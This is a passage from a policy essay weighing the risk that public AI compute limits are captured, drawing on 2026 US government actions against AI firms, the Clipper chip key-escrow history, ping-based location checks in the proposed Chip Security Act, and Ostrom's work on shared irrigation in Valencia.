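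VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approves of the government's cooperation with the companies. He doesn't name the models or explain why officials keep the process quiet. If his account is right, the United States already has an enforceable limit of a sort, but it has no expiry date or published threshold, and small developers can't find out what it forbids. It would be less credibly neutral than almost anything supporters of a public limit have proposed.

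A public limit could also expand. Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as training methods improved. Even if their reasons were honest, the programmer would see the same falling threshold as under a government determined to control everyone. A published formula for lowering the threshold would help her tell the difference, but it would not exempt her from the limit.

### Whether a design can bind future officials

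American courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly because the department had used two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says a federal court in California suspended one designation on 26 March, weeks after the dispute began. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). She also blocked President Trump's ban on Anthropic throughout the government.

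In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The government had argued that Lin's ruling was irrelevant because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

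The premise that no design can bind future officials is therefore false, since a court did stop the government from doing several things it wanted to do. But a weaker version survives, because officials who lose one power may have another with much the same effect, and judges will often defer to them when they cite war. A law requiring an AI limit to treat everyone equally would not have stopped the Pentagon from using a procurement law instead.

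Legal safeguards can still make selective use harder. Two days before the June order, Anthropic had itself called for a federal power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic complained that the order did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation. A well-written law might have required officials to state their evidence and allow a quick appeal, but it would also have given them a more direct way to block a model. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how freely officials can use the vaguer powers they have now, and the events of 2026 suggest they can do so quite freely.

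Hardware constrains people more tightly than law does. For example, nobody could use Buterin's all-or-nothing pause to punish one company. But the protection lasts only as long as the chips. A later government could order manufacturers to use a different device that could single out owners. Like Buterin's device, the new one might take over three years to cover 90% of the world's compute. That is long enough for an election in most democracies, and people would probably notice the change. But the delay wouldn't necessarily stop a government that stays popular or doesn't hold elections.

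### Wide distribution as the best defence

Some opponents of limits think the best protection is to spread powerful AI so widely that nobody can dominate anyone else. Howard argues that most people have good intentions, so if everyone had the best models, many more people would use them to find and fix threats than to create them, much as open-source programmers find flaws in one another's code. Howard also argues that if only a few companies had full access, criminals and governments would try to steal the models or take over the companies.

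In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter, organised by Microsoft, that made a similar argument. Willison notes in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June order illustrates the risk, since one letter to one company cut off all its customers. But companies can also capture the campaign against limits, and the signatories included Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Amazon, which rents out computing power.

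Distribution works best when defenders gain at least as much as attackers from the same model. In August, *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest the industry was right. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but users still have to install the fixes. Biological threats are harder to defend against because vaccines have to be physically made and delivered.

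Howard accepts that some equipment, such as machines that print DNA, needs protection. He argues that securing these machines would be a big job, but much smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. That seems right, and securing them would be worthwhile under any policy. But it would also rely on a different chokepoint, with its own inspectors and its own risk of capture. Howard presumably thinks inspectors of DNA printers couldn't do much damage, which makes his objection one of degree.

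His claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, is less convincing now. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so the most important use may happen inside the laboratory before a model is released. A rule on use alone would have to cover that work, and would then closely resemble a rule on development.

### Whether capture is worse than no limit

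The remaining premise compares two harms, and hardliners often compare them in the wrong way. They count the whole risk of domination against the limit, although some of that risk would exist anyway. A limit is worth having if:

r × C > (q₁ − q₀) × H

Here r is how much the limit reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe, and C is the harm a catastrophe would do. The probability that someone comes to dominate everyone else is q₁ with the limit and q₀ without it, and H is the harm that domination would do.

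Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose q₁ is 50%, q₀ is 35%, and the two harms are equally bad. The limit would then need to reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 15 percentage points. Ignoring q₀ would raise that threshold to 50 points. If a catastrophe were five times as bad as domination, because people can sometimes overthrow a tyrant but can't reverse extinction, the threshold would fall from 15 points to 3. Hardliners can reply that a tyrant with very capable AI might never fall, which would make the two harms closer in severity.

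Buterin's comparison of islands with the steppe, in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, suggests that a world without limits could produce the same domination that hardliners fear from enforcement. It therefore bears on q₀, the probability of domination without a limit. The events of 2026 suggest that q₀ is fairly high, since all three government interventions took place without a public limit on AI development. They also raise q₁, the probability with a limit, because the same officials might help run it. If stronger enforcement machinery would make those officials much more dangerous, q₁ could still be much higher than q₀.

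Hardliners can also attack r. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines that the United States restricts AI while other countries carry on. In its scenario, the world is back where it started within one to four years, except that the research has moved to places that care less about safety. This is a strong objection to a limit in one country, especially if the best Chinese models are only around 90 days behind, as estimates cited by Wheatley suggest. It is much weaker against a limit that also binds China.

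Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that it is worth trying, even if it tends to work badly, because a world without it would be even more dangerous. Ngo is right to dislike this kind of argument, because it would excuse almost any law. LawAI makes a better case by defending particular bills, such as New York's RAISE Act, which would require developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and adopt appropriate safeguards. LawAI thinks that critics have found real faults in such bills, but that if modest bills fail, the likely result is a worse law or none.

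### What better design can change

The table lists the most useful safeguard against each kind of capture, and the part of the problem that it would leave.

| Version of the argument | Likely failure | Safeguard | What the safeguard can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies capture the limit | Lenient checks for them and high costs for newcomers | A published test, with no board choosing who may compete | Lobbying for a different test |
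| The state captures it | Officials punish critics or exempt their own projects | Enforcement that treats every large developer alike, with signers from several countries | Use of other laws against the same people |
| The limit gradually spreads | Lower thresholds and new subjects | A fixed formula, and expiry unless most participants renew it | Informal requests, and new devices in later chips |
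| Wide distribution is safer | Defenders lose access to useful AI | Freedom for small projects and existing models | Attackers' use of the same freedom |

Design cannot remove the need for a chokepoint, although it can keep the chokepoint away from small developers. Its main benefit is reducing what someone gains by controlling the chokepoint. A president who can only help stop every industrial chip at once, including the army's, has very little temptation to abuse that power, because it can't be used to switch off a single critic. The same feature makes a justified pause more disruptive in an emergency.

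Good design can also bind future officials for a while, as long as they don't bypass the limit, but it can't restrain a legislature that wants a new power or an intelligence agency that asks for a favour in private. Independent courts and a free press offer more protection against both, and countries without them would be poor places to keep any of the keys.

The comparison of harms depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and how governments would respond to a disaster if no limit were in place. Better design of the limit cannot resolve either question. Expiry dates and narrow coverage reduce what someone who captured the limit could do with it, but a hardline decentralist who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept the rest of this analysis and still reasonably reject the limit.

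## The Clipper chip and the end of government key escrow

Sharing a power among several parties is a common remedy for capture, and the US government proposed it in the 1990s for the power to listen to encrypted phone calls. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that could encrypt calls on ordinary phones, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, which AT&T adopted after the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices. Matt Blaze, then a young cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, soon found a flaw in the design.

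The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented on 16 April as a voluntary way to give people stronger encryption without ending wiretaps. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that the authorities can obtain it.

### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, the usual commercial cipher at the time. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper who tried every key would need about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many attempts. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, it would be 36 years (24 halvings) before trying every Skipjack key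 cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

Every chip also had a permanent key of its own. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent one and sent the result in an access field:

80 bits (encrypted temporary key) + 32 bits (serial number) + 16 bits (check value) = 128 bits

It encrypted the whole field with another secret key, which was the same in every chip. To listen to a call, the police would:

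1. record the call and open the access field with the shared key, which gave them the chip's serial number;
2. send the serial number to two escrow agents, with a statement that they had legal authority for the wiretap;
3. combine the two halves of the chip's permanent key that the agents sent back;
4. use the permanent key to recover the temporary key, and the temporary key to decrypt the call.

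Neither half was useful alone. Suppose a chip's key was 1011 and one agent held the random number 0110. The other agent would hold 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two halves the same way recovers 1011. But an agent who sees only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because every four-digit key is still equally likely.

Clipper already had a multi-party safeguard. Its 2-of-2 scheme required key shares from both escrow agents, so either agent could block a wiretap by refusing, and a thief would have to steal both shares.

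### Why two agents reassured so few people

The FBI understood that the public would need to trust the key-holders. In *Clipper Encryption*, a briefing to the White House, the bureau's director, Sessions (1993), proposed two "disinterested" custodians from outside law enforcement. He wrote that the procedures had to be flawless and also create "a strong perception" that they were.

A year later, the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the agents. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the other was an office in the Treasury. Both departments answered to the president. NIST had worked with the NSA and the FBI on the Clipper standard. The Treasury included the Customs Service, which in 1993 had opened an investigation into the export of PGP, a free encryption program.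 Neither agent seemed likely to refuse a request that the rest of the government supported.

The rules didn't encourage the escrow agents to refuse requests either. Under the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994), a federal agency certified that it had legal authority and gave a reference such as a court docket number. Each escrow agent then had to release its half of the key. The agents could check whether the certification was complete, but they had little power to question whether it was true. A government lawyer would confirm it afterwards, and the department would monitor compliance itself. If officials broke these procedures, a defendant could not use the breach to exclude evidence from an otherwise lawful wiretap.

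NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarises 320 public comments on the plan. Nearly all of the 298 from companies, industry groups and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had forwarded 225 of them, so they were not a random sample of public opinion. But many of the objections were good. Some commenters said the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. One pointed out that the chip itself did not truly enforce control by two parties, and NIST acknowledged that two-party control had not been among the original design criteria. Officials would rely on administrative controls instead.

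Another commenter noticed that anyone who obtained the permanent key to a phone's chip could decrypt all of that phone's past and future calls. The rules required agencies to give up the key when a wiretap ended, but the phone's owner could not confirm that they had.

Owners could not examine the cipher, Skipjack, either. Brickell and colleagues, five outside experts the government invited to inspect it, found no significant weakness, but they lacked the time for a full evaluation and relied partly on the NSA's account of its own tests. They also concluded that Skipjack would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked. One reason for the secrecy was to stop people from building compatible phones that left out the field that gave the government access. The government declassified the cipher on 24 June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) had written up their first analysis,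 *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, by the next day.

Many people also suspected that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. NIST replied that the administration had promised not to propose new limits on encryption. But the White House had declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption, and a classified 1992 FBI report had argued for banning encryption that the police could not read. The suspicion was reasonable, though no ban followed.

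### A flaw in the check and a shortage of buyers

In 1994, Blaze discovered that callers could evade key escrow by forging the access field. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless this field passed a 16-bit check, but 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a computer could find a false field that passed by trying random ones. The callers would still have Skipjack's protection, while the police would recover nothing useful. He had been experimenting with a related device that the NSA had lent him, and the agency had agreed beforehand that he could publish the results.

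NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective. This was partly fair, because criminals who wanted to avoid escrow could buy a different product. Lengthening the check would also have been a fairly ordinary repair, since a 64-bit check would have taken 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, times as many attempts to defeat. But the front-page story in *The New York Times* was a serious problem, because the system had to look faultless.

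Sales were poor. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encryption devices by early 1996, some without Clipper. The FBI had planned to buy 9,000. If it did, other customers bought at most about 6,000, including devices without Clipper. According to a photograph caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

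The devices cost over $1,000 each, and NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The running cost alone would be nearly $1,800 a year per phone if spread over 9,000 phones. The government hoped for far more users, and the same escrow agents also held keys for a computer card that the military was buying in large numbers. But Clipper required a special chip, while software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no extra cost.

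Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (1993), complained that the administration had made its decision before consulting the public. Stephen Walker (1994), of the security company Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that escrow should require a law that the Supreme Court had found constitutional. He evidently did not object to every form of escrow, since his company soon offered a commercial escrow product. Businesses had good reasons to want a spare key, since an employee might lose one or leave the company, but they were much less willing to give a spare to the government.

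### Key recovery and the export rules

Export rules gave the government more leverage than the chip did. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but exporters needed a licence because the law treated encryption as a munition. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that companies often made only the weaker version they could export, and sold it to Americans too. The rules therefore limited encryption inside the United States, even though no law restricted its use there.

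The rules also made an odd distinction between printed code and code on disk. People abroad had bought over 1,500 copies of *Applied Cryptography*, a book that contained the code for several ciphers, but the State Department classed a disk of the same code as a defence article. A judge in Washington dismissed a challenge to that decision in March 1996. In California the same year, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won a ruling that code was speech and that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment.

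In July 1996, the administration proposed a revised system called "key recovery". Trusted private companies could hold the keys, and owners could recover their own keys. This partly answered the complaint that both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. In October, the government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later products. It would renew their licences every six months only if they made progress. Responsibility for civilian encryption then moved from the State Department to the Department of Commerce.

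| Date | Longest key for ordinary software exports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40 bits | Government review |
| 1995 (proposal) | 64 bits | Approved agents hold the keys |
| October 1996 | 56 bits | A commitment to build key recovery |
| 1998 | 56 bits | One-time review, with no recovery plan |
| January 2000 | Any length | One-time review, and no sales to a few embargoed countries |

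Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop key recovery that eventually grew to more than fifty members. Membership might help companies get export licences, so it doesn't show that they trusted the scheme. The 56-bit concession lost much of its value in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The rules of January 2000 largely ended the export fight.

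### What the security experts objected to

In 1997, eleven security specialists, including Blaze, examined whether key recovery could work regardless of who held the keys. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* concluded that it would be expensive and make users less secure. Officials wanted to obtain keys within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. The specialists judged that building a system to do this for thousands of agencies and millions of users would be extremely complex and "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Each store of keys would also attract thieves and spies.

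Jarvis and Martin note that a group with industry funding coordinated the study. The companies liked its conclusion, but other specialists could check the technical arguments. Officials could no longer answer critics by saying that the government knew more about encryption.

The dispute returned after Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default in 2014. All eleven specialists and four colleagues responded in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), which argued that guaranteed access for governments would do more damage than it would have in 1997 because much more now depended on secure computers. Many services had also started using temporary keys that they deleted after each conversation, so that a later theft would not expose old messages. An escrow agent would have to preserve the access that deleting the keys was meant to remove. *Keys Under Doormats* also argued that if an American company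 had to unlock messages for the FBI, other countries could demand the same.

The two reports showed that nobody had produced a workable design for safe access, though neither proved that safe access was impossible. They also showed that splitting a key between two agents did not remove most of the difficulties, because each half still had to be available quickly and somebody still had to put the halves together.

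### Which explanation fits the record

The Clipper chip had failed by about 1996 because few people wanted to buy it. The wider escrow policy failed later, for somewhat different reasons. Officials pursued it for several more years, proposing that private parties hold the keys and offering export licences as an incentive.

Bad engineering was not the main reason for either failure. The short check value embarrassed the government and may have hastened Clipper's end, but engineers could have lengthened it. Blaze himself thinks the system would probably have failed anyway, because of its cost and the danger of keeping so many keys in one place.

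Free software such as PGP had little direct influence. Several people whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed remembered it as too difficult for most users, and the NSA expected amateur encryption to contain mistakes. Foreign encryption products mattered more, because customers who disliked the American rules could buy them instead. In 1993, an American software industry group counted 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. Most other rich countries also declined to support escrow.

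Jarvis and Martin conclude that lost markets were decisive in defeating key escrow. Microsoft and its allies argued that foreign customers would not trust American products if the US government could obtain the keys. The evidence comes from only about a dozen interviews, held more than twenty years after the events, and the witnesses disagree. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought court rulings and public anger had defeated the policy. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, said the policy papers sent to the president never treated the court cases as important.

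The industry's argument may have succeeded without being entirely true. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, said nobody looked at it very closely. He suggested that a company selling phones in Turkey could have left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. Baker had worked for the losing side, but he was right that the companies had much better evidence of the harm from export limits than of how customers would react to escrow.

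The record therefore supports the view that the government gave up mainly because of lost markets. Civil-liberties groups were useful allies but would probably have lost alone. Principle still mattered, because the commercial argument depended on customers' distrust of whoever held the keys. The government never tested whether the public would have trusted two agents who were really independent. People would have the same reason to distrust a scheme that requires several signatures to run AI chips if its signers answered to one government, or if the chips' owners could not check how it worked.

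## Location checks on AI chips as a present-day test

The US Congress is close to enacting the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up somewhere forbidden. Opponents already compare it to the Clipper chip. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China and sets no limit on training. But anyone enforcing a compute threshold would also need to know where the chips are, so the bill gives decentralists a specific proposal to judge.

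Smuggling also matters for a compute threshold. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund paper defending the bill, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the earlier example and ran together at 40% utilisation, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the original version, which gave exporters 180 days to fit advanced chips with location verification. Exporters also had to tell the Department of Commerce if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it. Stronger protections would follow in later phases.

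The bill has since become more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and electronic location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

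The committee's version gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner might know the date in advance and borrow chips to replace the missing ones. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the point is good, and the department could address it by auditing at short notice.

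By July 2026, senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The chip bill gained support in November, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House then saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports.

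Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to it on 3 December. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the final text was still to come. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this one passes in December with the one-year deadline intact, exporters may not face the requirement until the end of 2027.

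### Estimating distance from delay

One electronic method, ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A simple version would work like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, to confirm that the right chip replied.
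4. The server halves the delay, because the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies it by the signal's speed.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

(0.004 seconds ÷ 2) × 200,000 km per second = 400 km

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A radio link can carry signals about 50% faster than fibre, which would raise the limit in the example to 600 km but still rule out Hong Kong.

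The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A slow reply therefore proves very little about where the chip is. The server can get a tighter limit by sending many messages and using the fastest reply. Servers in other cities can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each of them.

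A smuggler can make a chip look further from the server by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer than the signal's speed allows. The smuggler could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a machine near the server, which would then answer for the chip. This is difficult, but a government might manage it. The owner also has to trust the server's operator, who could report a longer delay than the real one.

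Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates about 50 miles, which corresponds to 0.8 milliseconds of round-trip delay. Either would be accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not to reliably distinguish it from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

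A location check also can't show who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, points out that a server in Singapore could belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. The Department of Commerce has tried to deal with this separately. The rules on remote access it issued in November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

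The delay also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or for how long, so location checks alone could not enforce a compute threshold. They would work more like a self-updating chip registry, with the same risk of misuse. The programmer with eight chips would probably be exempt if she lived in the United States, because the bill covers exports. If she lived in Brazil, a check could show roughly which city she was in, which whoever sold her the chips presumably already knows.

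### Whether the bill repeats Clipper

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the bill, like Clipper, would add a function for the government's benefit that others could exploit. American customers would buy the same chips, so a foreign hacker who broke the mechanism might locate the US military's computers, or even disable them. The group was writing about the original bill, which would also have required officials to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. It feared that a compulsory kill switch would come next, and that hospitals and other essential services might depend on chips that had one.

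The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that finding a chip is very different from decrypting a call. The location software would not read the owner's data or affect the chip's work. Owners could install it as an update, whereas Clipper needed special hardware and a secret cipher. Companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

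The Action Fund is right about what location checks do, but it goes too far in claiming that the bill forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring one. Officials couldn't use the bill to demand a kill switch, but they might be able to use another law, and a manufacturer could add one voluntarily. The promise that data stays with companies is also weaker than it sounds, since a company could hand the data over if officials asked.

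Software makes the checks cheaper to introduce but also easier to extend. The firmware version of offline licensing that Petrie suggested could be introduced the same way. An owner who already had to install Nvidia's software to keep buying chips would find it hard to refuse a version that could also slow the chips down. Critics have good reason to worry about such an extension, even if the bill itself would not make it.

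The Clipper chip's history supports critics of location checks less than they suggest. The flaw that Matt Blaze found in 1994 let callers keep the government out, but it didn't help anyone else listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is therefore wrong to say that it allowed unauthorized access through the government's backdoor. The nearest equivalent would be a smuggler faking a chip's location, which would make the checks less useful but wouldn't expose other owners. Location software could still have flaws that did expose them, but Clipper's flaw isn't evidence of that.

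### How Nvidia and China reacted

China accused Nvidia of having a backdoor in its chips long before Congress was ready to require location checks. In late July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

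Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. He wrote that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use these processors, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

The summons came less than three months after Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bill, so the proposal alone may have made Chinese officials suspicious. They also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on American chips, because China wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when senators planned to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the defence bill. It called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

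Nvidia has accepted some kinds of tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it as saying that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. In 2025, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring its processors. The tool estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest reports that the software on the customer's machines is open source and cannot change their settings. But Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so operators can't use it to prove an H100's identity.

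On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The tool already covers over 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

The announcement makes the industry's earlier doubts about feasibility look weak. In March, the trade association that Nvidia belongs to called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could obviously do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and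 Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about his account.

Nvidia's new requirement also makes it harder to call the software user-controlled, because a neocloud that refuses to install it may not be able to buy chips. Some customers will accept the requirement anyway. Richard Rudometkin, whose company supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that he would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped his customers get approval. He was more worried that the government's new export rules might end up "vilifying an entire region".

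### How far the comparison goes

The table compares Clipper and the location checks with Buterin's pause, which nobody has built.

| Question | Clipper | Location checks under the bill | Buterin's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it collect? | Keys that can decrypt calls | Approximate locations or audit results | Nothing from chip owners, apart from inspections of some chips |
| Who holds the power? | Two US agencies under the president | The Department of Commerce sets the rules, and companies hold the data | Three international bodies, any of which can stop the chips |
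| Can outsiders audit it? | No, because the cipher was secret | Partly, since Nvidia has published some of the software | Yes, if the design and the weekly messages are public |
| Does it bind its authors? | Barely, because the government held the keys to its own phones | No, because it covers exports | Yes, unless they make chips without the device |
| What alternatives do users have? | Foreign products and free software | Very few for the most advanced chips | Consumer devices and older chips |

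Location checks most resemble Clipper in that one government would control them. The United States would decide which places were forbidden and how companies abroad had to check their chips, but would exempt chips at home. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia would have no vote on the rules and might have no independent body to appeal to. Export controls already fall well short of credible neutrality, and location checks would make them easier to enforce without making them fairer.

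The bargain is also similar to the one in 1996, when the government let companies export stronger encryption if they promised to build in key recovery. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund now argues that location checks would allow more exports to trusted countries, because officials could stop blocking whole regions to prevent smuggling. That would benefit honest customers, but they would depend on the same government to keep its side of the bargain.

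Hidden functions are a smaller problem than they were with Clipper, because anyone can read the monitoring software Nvidia has published, whereas Clipper's cipher was secret. But customers still can't see everything inside the chip, and they have to trust Nvidia's signing keys. A foreign government that suspects Nvidia of working with American officials is unlikely to find the published software very reassuring.

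Location checks differ from Clipper in what a thief or a dishonest official could learn. Someone with Clipper's keys could have decrypted private conversations, whereas someone with every location record would learn roughly where the chips were, and satellites can already spot the largest data centres. That could still be dangerous for a military site, but most people would lose much less privacy than they would have with Clipper.

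Clipper's customers could also choose foreign products or free software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location checks might similarly push buyers towards Chinese chips. But chips can't be downloaded like software, and only a few companies can design or make the best ones. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it already isn't counting on much of the revenue that a Chinese boycott would threaten.

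Lost markets were the main reason key escrow failed, and they are much less likely to stop location checks. Hardliners therefore can't count on customers to reject a control they distrust. Supporters shouldn't treat widespread use of Fleet Intelligence as a sign of trust, because companies that need Nvidia's chips would probably install it even if they distrusted it.

This makes any later extension of the checks more important. Reporting a chip's rough location gives the US government fairly little power over the chip's owner. If a future version slowed or stopped chips that failed a check, one government could disable computers abroad while leaving its own running. Buterin's pause would require that government to stop its own computers too.

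## Many overlapping authorities instead of one

Location checks would put one government in charge of rules for chip owners worldwide. Decentralists who want a limit without a single ruler can find a more hopeful model in the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, where each person's use leaves less for everyone else and people are hard to keep out.

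*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) described communities that had kept shared resources productive for centuries without relying on private ownership or government control. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who shared an open pasture would inevitably ruin it, and many scholars concluded that such resources needed one or the other to survive.

### How Valencia's farmers share water

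Eighty-four farmers who used two canals near Valencia, Spain, met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to agree on who had a right to the water, who would maintain the canals and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Farmers there still govern their own canals. When water is short, they take turns in a fixed order. A farmer may take as much as his crops need, as long as he doesn't waste any, but if he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round.

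The fixed order makes cheating easy to spot, because the next farmer in line is usually working near the canal and watching the person ahead of him. The farmers also pay guards to patrol, and they elect an official called a syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself. Anyone can bring a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or a syndic to the Water Tribunal, which the syndics hold every Thursday outside the cathedral. The hearings are public and involve no lawyers. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part, and the others decide on the spot.

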